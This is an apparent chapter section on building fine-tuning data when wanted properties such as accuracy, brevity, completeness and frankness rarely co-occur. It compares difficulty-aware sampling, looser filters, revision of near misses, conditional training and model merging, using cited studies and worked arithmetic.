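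## Building training data when wanted properties rarely occur together

To teach a model a property it mostly lacks, a developer needs examples of that property, which are scarce when they must have several other properties too. If the summariser's four properties are independent, as in the earlier example, only 1.2% of its summaries pass all four filters, or about 7,680 of the 640,000 it writes for 10,000 reports. The developer can search harder for summaries that pass, accept summaries that meet fewer criteria, fix those that narrowly fail, train on every summary with labels, or train a separate model for each property.

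### Sampling more where few responses pass

*Difficulty-aware sampling* spends extra samples on the prompts that need them. Tong and colleagues, who measured the bias toward easy problems in MetaMathQA, proposed this procedure in 2024:

1. Set a target number of accepted responses for each prompt.
2. Sample responses to the prompt until it reaches its target.
3. Stop at a fixed maximum number of samples and keep whatever has passed.

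In the "Uniform" version, every mathematics problem has a target of 40 correct responses. In "Prop2Diff", the target is proportional to the share of attempts that fail, ranging from at least one response for the easiest problems to 192 for the hardest.

If all 10,000 reports had the same acceptance rate and a target of one summary, sampling each up to 256 times would take 795,000 samples, and about 95% of reports would contribute a summary. If the rate were instead 10% for 1,000 reports and 0.22% for the other 9,000, getting one summary of every report would take about 4.1 million samples. The procedure changes only how many summaries each report contributes. It doesn't remove differences between accepted and rejected summaries of the same report, such as a tendency for accepted ones to have more headings.

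Tong and colleagues compared Prop2Diff with drawing the same number of samples for every problem, using training sets of about 590,000 examples each. The scores are percentages, and the average covers six mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | MATH | GSM8K | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 39.7 → 46.6 | 81.7 → 81.1 | 35.2 → 39.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 38.7 → 45.5 | 82.3 → 81.1 | 34.3 → 38.8 |
| DeepSeekMath 7B | 53.0 → 53.6 | 88.2 → 86.8 | 48.3 → 49.4 |
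| Llama 3 70B | 53.1 → 56.1 | 90.3 → 89.6 | 48.5 → 49.3 |

Favouring hard problems slightly lowered accuracy on the easy problems in GSM8K for all four models. The Uniform version avoided this but had a smaller average gain. Sampling took about 150 million responses and 160 days on one A100. Adding a single correct response for each neglected hard problem did little to improve accuracy on MATH, so one frank summary per report may not be enough either.

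Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Phase LLM Reasoning*, used a simpler schedule, making two attempts at every problem, ten more at those without a correct response, and 100 more at those still unsolved. They added the results to an existing set of solutions and trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on both. Compared with training on the existing set alone, scores rose by up to 1.5 points on four benchmarks and fell by up to 3.4 on three. Responses to GSM8K problems shrank from 1,141 tokens to 379, perhaps partly because the researchers had kept answers of medium length. They didn't compare their schedule with one that makes the same number of attempts at every problem, and score changes this small could be due to chance. In *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026), for example, accuracy on hard problems after filtered training varied by 4 to 8 points with the random seed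 and the data sample.

*Reinforce-Ada* (Xiong, Ye and colleagues, 2025) warns that if a developer divides the sampling budget using success rates estimated from a few samples, hard prompts will usually have no successes, get an estimate of zero and drop out. With eight samples, this would happen to 91% of the summariser's reports. The paper's alternative for reinforcement learning is to sample each prompt until there are enough correct and incorrect responses, up to 32 in total, then train on four of them. This brought Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B to an average accuracy of 47.6%, compared with 45.3% for GRPO with groups of four and 47.3% with groups of 16. Each step took 2.8 times as long as with groups of four. But the researchers had first removed every problem that the starting model failed 16 times out of 16, a rule that would exclude 82% of the reports.

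Some methods draw fewer samples for prompts that rarely yield an accepted response. *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (Yao, Hao and colleagues, 2025) sets the number of samples for each prompt from its acceptance rate and the size of its gradients, and reduces that number as the acceptance rate nears zero. Training converged two to four times as fast as when every prompt got the same number of samples. *S3AC* (2026) predicts difficulty before sampling and favours prompts of medium difficulty, but keeps a minimum chance of selecting very hard ones.

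Other changes to reinforcement learning could harm left-out properties. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) argues that resampling mostly teaches a model to avoid the wrong answers it has written, so the paper's method multiplies the advantage of rare correct answers. For the summariser, multiplying the advantage of the few frank summaries would also amplify anything else unusual about them. *DARE* (2026) gives hard prompts more samples but also rewards longer reasoning on them, and a developer who wants brevity should leave out that reward.

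### Accepting less than all four

A looser filter keeps more of the samples. The table shows how many of the 640,000 summaries different rules would keep, assuming the four properties are independent.

| Rule | Kept | Accurate | Brief | Complete | Frank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 640,000 | 60% | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| All four properties | 7,680 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| At least three of four | 101,120 | 95% | 92% | 89% | 32% |
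| Accurate and frank | 38,400 | 100% | 50% | 40% | 100% |

The majority rule keeps 13 times as much data as the strict filter, and every property is still more common in the kept data than among all samples. But two-thirds of the kept summaries aren't frank, so training on them teaches much less frankness.

Majority rules are riskier when properties conflict. Suppose the frank summaries are all long and incomplete because their hedges take up space, so each can meet at most two criteria. The strict filter then keeps nothing, and the developer notices the conflict at once. The majority rule still keeps about 85,000 summaries, but none is frank, and training on them would push the share of frank summaries from 10% toward zero.

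Averaging graded scores has a similar weakness. A summary that scores 0.9 on three properties and 0.3 on frankness averages 0.75, the same as one that scores 0.75 on all four. As with an equally weighted reward, keeping the summaries with the highest averages can even reduce frankness if frankness conflicts enough with the other three properties.

Keeping the best summary of each report always yields one summary per report, 10,000 in all, even when the best one is bad. *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping* (2025) shows that this best-of-N selection still maximises a reward with a KL penalty, but the reward is a reshaped version of the one the developer specified.

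Minimum standards prevent these trade-offs for the properties they cover. The developer can require every summary to be accurate and frank, then, for each report, keep the one that does best on brevity and completeness. About 98% of reports have a summary that meets both standards. The chosen summary has all four properties for 54% of reports, and for most of the others it lacks only brevity or completeness. But if the developer ranks summaries by completeness alone, brevity is left out again.

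A filter can also be probabilistic. *Ada-RS* (2026), a method for teaching models when to skip lengthy reasoning, randomly selects which responses to keep, giving needlessly long ones a lower chance. The summariser produces 15,360 summaries that are accurate, complete and frank, half of them brief. Keeping all the brief ones and a quarter of the rest gives 9,600 summaries, 80% of them brief. That is 25% more data than with the strict filter, but the other 20% of the summaries still train the model to write long ones.

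### Repairing near misses

About 69,000 of the summaries are accurate, brief and complete but not frank. The developer can ask the model to revise each one to state the uncertainty, then run all four checks again. If one revision in three passes, the training set grows from 7,680 to 30,720 summaries. This takes only about 69,000 more samples, but the checks have to catch revisions that drop a main point or add 50 words.

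Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improvement Towards Pareto Optimality*, show why the second check matters. They started with pairs of responses in which each was better on a different objective. A 7-billion-parameter model wrote new responses, criticised them on both objectives and revised them. The researchers kept a revision only if it appeared to beat both original responses on both objectives, then trained the model to prefer it. Replacing this check with a random selection of the same size did more harm than leaving out the revision step.

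The check also missed some losses because it relied on reward estimates from the models being trained. On a safety data set, a separate reward model scored the selected responses as much more harmless than the originals, but slightly less helpful than the originals preferred for helpfulness. On the other data set, verbosity, one of the objectives, rose by 27%, a change that a developer who wants short summaries would count as a regression.

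Rewriting can also supply combinations that no data set contains. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Lightweight Multi Aspect Controlled Text Generation Solution For Large Language Models*, started with film reviews labelled by sentiment, news labelled by topic and comments labelled by toxicity, but had no texts labelled for all three. They used GPT-3.5 to add the missing labels, describe existing ones in more detail, and rewrite texts from one collection to fit the labels of another. They discarded the 10% of rewrites least similar to the originals. They also discarded the most similar half, because the model had sometimes copied its input.

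| Training data for Qwen2.5-3B | All three correct | Sentiment | Topic | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 22.1% | 98.9% | 41.9% | 51.4% |
| With new labels only | 29.7% | 93.3% | 55.6% | 59.7% |
| With new labels and rewrites | 47.6% | 77.8% | 71.1% | 82.8% |

The rewrites made the largest difference, but sentiment control became much worse. A developer who measured only the joint success rate would have missed this. The summariser could similarly become franker but less accurate, even while more of its summaries had all four properties.

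### Labelling every response

*Conditional training* also uses the summaries that lack some of the wanted properties. The developer puts labels in front of every summary, such as "accurate, brief, incomplete, not frank", and trains the model on all 640,000. When using the model, the developer requests "accurate, brief, complete, frank" in the prompt. With unlimited data and ideal training, this produces the same summaries as filtering for all four properties. With limited data, it works better because the model learns frankness from 64,000 summaries instead of 7,680. The developer can also request a different combination later without retraining.

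However, the method needs every score for every sample, while a filter can reject a sample at the first failed check. It also helps preserve only the labelled properties. If the labels cover completeness but not brevity, requesting a complete summary will produce the same mix of lengths as filtering for completeness. All reports contribute equally to the full training set, but the examples with all four properties still come mostly from the easier reports.

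*Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) traces the idea to CTRL, a 2019 language model trained on documents labelled with codes for features such as their source. In 2023, Korbak and colleagues applied it to human preferences by marking pretraining text as good or bad according to scores for qualities such as toxicity. SteerLM, also from 2023, used labels in supervised fine-tuning instead, with several at once, including helpfulness and humour. Rewards-in-Context (2024) put scores from several reward models into the prompt so users could choose a trade-off.

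Cui, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested conditional training on a larger scale in *Introspective X Training*. They used a judge model to rate each document from 1 to 5, then trained on the text with a label from "low" to "high" in front of it. For a 7.5-billion-parameter model trained from scratch, average benchmark scores rose from 43.1 to 48.7. In a related experiment, the gain nearly disappeared when the prompt contained no label.

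The gains in supervised fine-tuning were smaller, at 0.8 to 1.7 points on three data sets. Cui and colleagues suggest that these data sets had too few bad examples for labels to help much. The gains may not come from fine-tuning, since the models had also trained with labels in the previous stage. On the most heavily filtered data set, coding scores fell by 0.9 points. Most of the experiments used a single quality label, so they don't show whether a model can satisfy four requests at once.

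Labels can also keep different kinds of data apart. Liu, Huang and colleagues trained a model on their two sets of solutions combined. It scored 73.0% on MATH-500 when the training data didn't mark each solution's source, and 76.0% when it did.

A label written as ordinary text may compete with the user's own words, and an adversarial prompt might override it. *Steerable by Design* (2026) therefore gives the model its control signals through a separate channel during pretraining and tests whether the signals still work under adversarial prompts.

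### Combinations missing from the training data

If none of the 640,000 summaries has all four properties, a model asked for all four must combine properties it has never seen all together. Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Seen to Unseen*, tested this with conversations labelled by emotion and by type of act, such as informing or asking a question. They trained models on 18 combinations of emotion and act and held out six others, but every emotion and every act appeared in training.

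A model trained with CTRL's method expressed the right emotion 71.3% of the time for familiar combinations and 67.3% for new ones. Its accuracy for acts fell from 43.2% to 33.5%. A model without any control signal scored 27.8% for acts on the new combinations, so the act labels had lost much of their effect. The researchers' own method nearly eliminated these drops by also training the model to assign the real response a lower probability when one of the labels was wrong. Its accuracy fell by only 0.4 points for emotions and 0.1 for acts.

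These experiments used DialoGPT, a small, older model, and the labels don't inherently conflict. A happy question isn't much harder to write than a happy statement, whereas a brief summary with ten main points and several caveats may be impossible. The results are therefore weak evidence about how a current model would handle a new combination of competing properties.

Combinations that are present but rare in the training data cause similar problems. In *Multi-Aspect Controllable Text Generation with Disentangled Counterfactual Augmentation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) point out that business news is usually negative in a common training set, so a model may learn to associate the topic with negativity and generate positive business news poorly. They sample the rare combinations more often during training and add artificial ones by recombining the model's internal representations of topic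 and sentiment.

Drawing rare examples more often has a limit because the model sees the same examples repeatedly. If the developer wants summaries with all four properties to make up a quarter of the training examples, and the model sees each of the remaining summaries once, it has to see each of the 7,680 summaries with all four properties about 27 times. In the experiments by Sumit and colleagues, even a second pass over the same answers reduced the variety of the model's outputs.

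### One model per property

A developer can do without examples that combine all the wanted properties. In *Rewarded Soups* (2023), Ramé and colleagues trained a separate model on each reward, all from the same starting point, and averaged the trained models' weights with one another rather than with the starting model's. The developer can choose how much weight each model gets in the average afterwards, without more training. For the summariser, one model could train for frankness on 64,000 frank summaries and another for brevity on 320,000 brief ones.

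Each model still has the side effects of its own filter. With the negative covariance from earlier, only 25% of the completeness model's summaries are brief, and only 20% of the brevity model's are complete. If half of the summaries came from each model, 62.5% would be brief and 60% would be complete, but only 22.5% would be both. Averaging the two models' weights could do better or worse.

Li and colleagues tested a version of the method in which each model learned from preferences about one objective. As they raised the share of training pairs on which the two objectives disagreed, the averaged models did worse on both. When that share reached 90%, the averaged models were hardly better than the starting model, probably because the two models had learned opposite preferences about most pairs and averaging them cancelled much of what each had learned.

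Combining the objectives during training generally worked better than averaging the specialised models' weights. Combining those models' token predictions during generation worked better still, but it requires running every model for each token. Training on revised responses that passed the check worked best, and it also improved the averaged models. These comparisons all used two objectives at a time and 7-billion-parameter models from 2023.

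### Which remedies researchers have compared

Li and colleagues made the most direct comparison, because they tested revision, merging and two other ways of combining objectives on the same data. Tong and colleagues compared difficulty-aware sampling with equal sampling on training sets of the same size, but the number of samples drawn differed. Cui and colleagues compared training on labelled documents with training on the same documents without labels.

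No study appears to have tested all of these remedies on the same rare combination of properties, and only the arithmetic supports the looser filters. A useful test would give each method the same amount of compute, then measure the share of responses with all the wanted properties, each property separately, and a few properties that no method scored. For the summariser, revision would be a sensible method to try first, since the 69,000 near misses already exist and a trial on a few hundred would show how many pass all four checks once revised.
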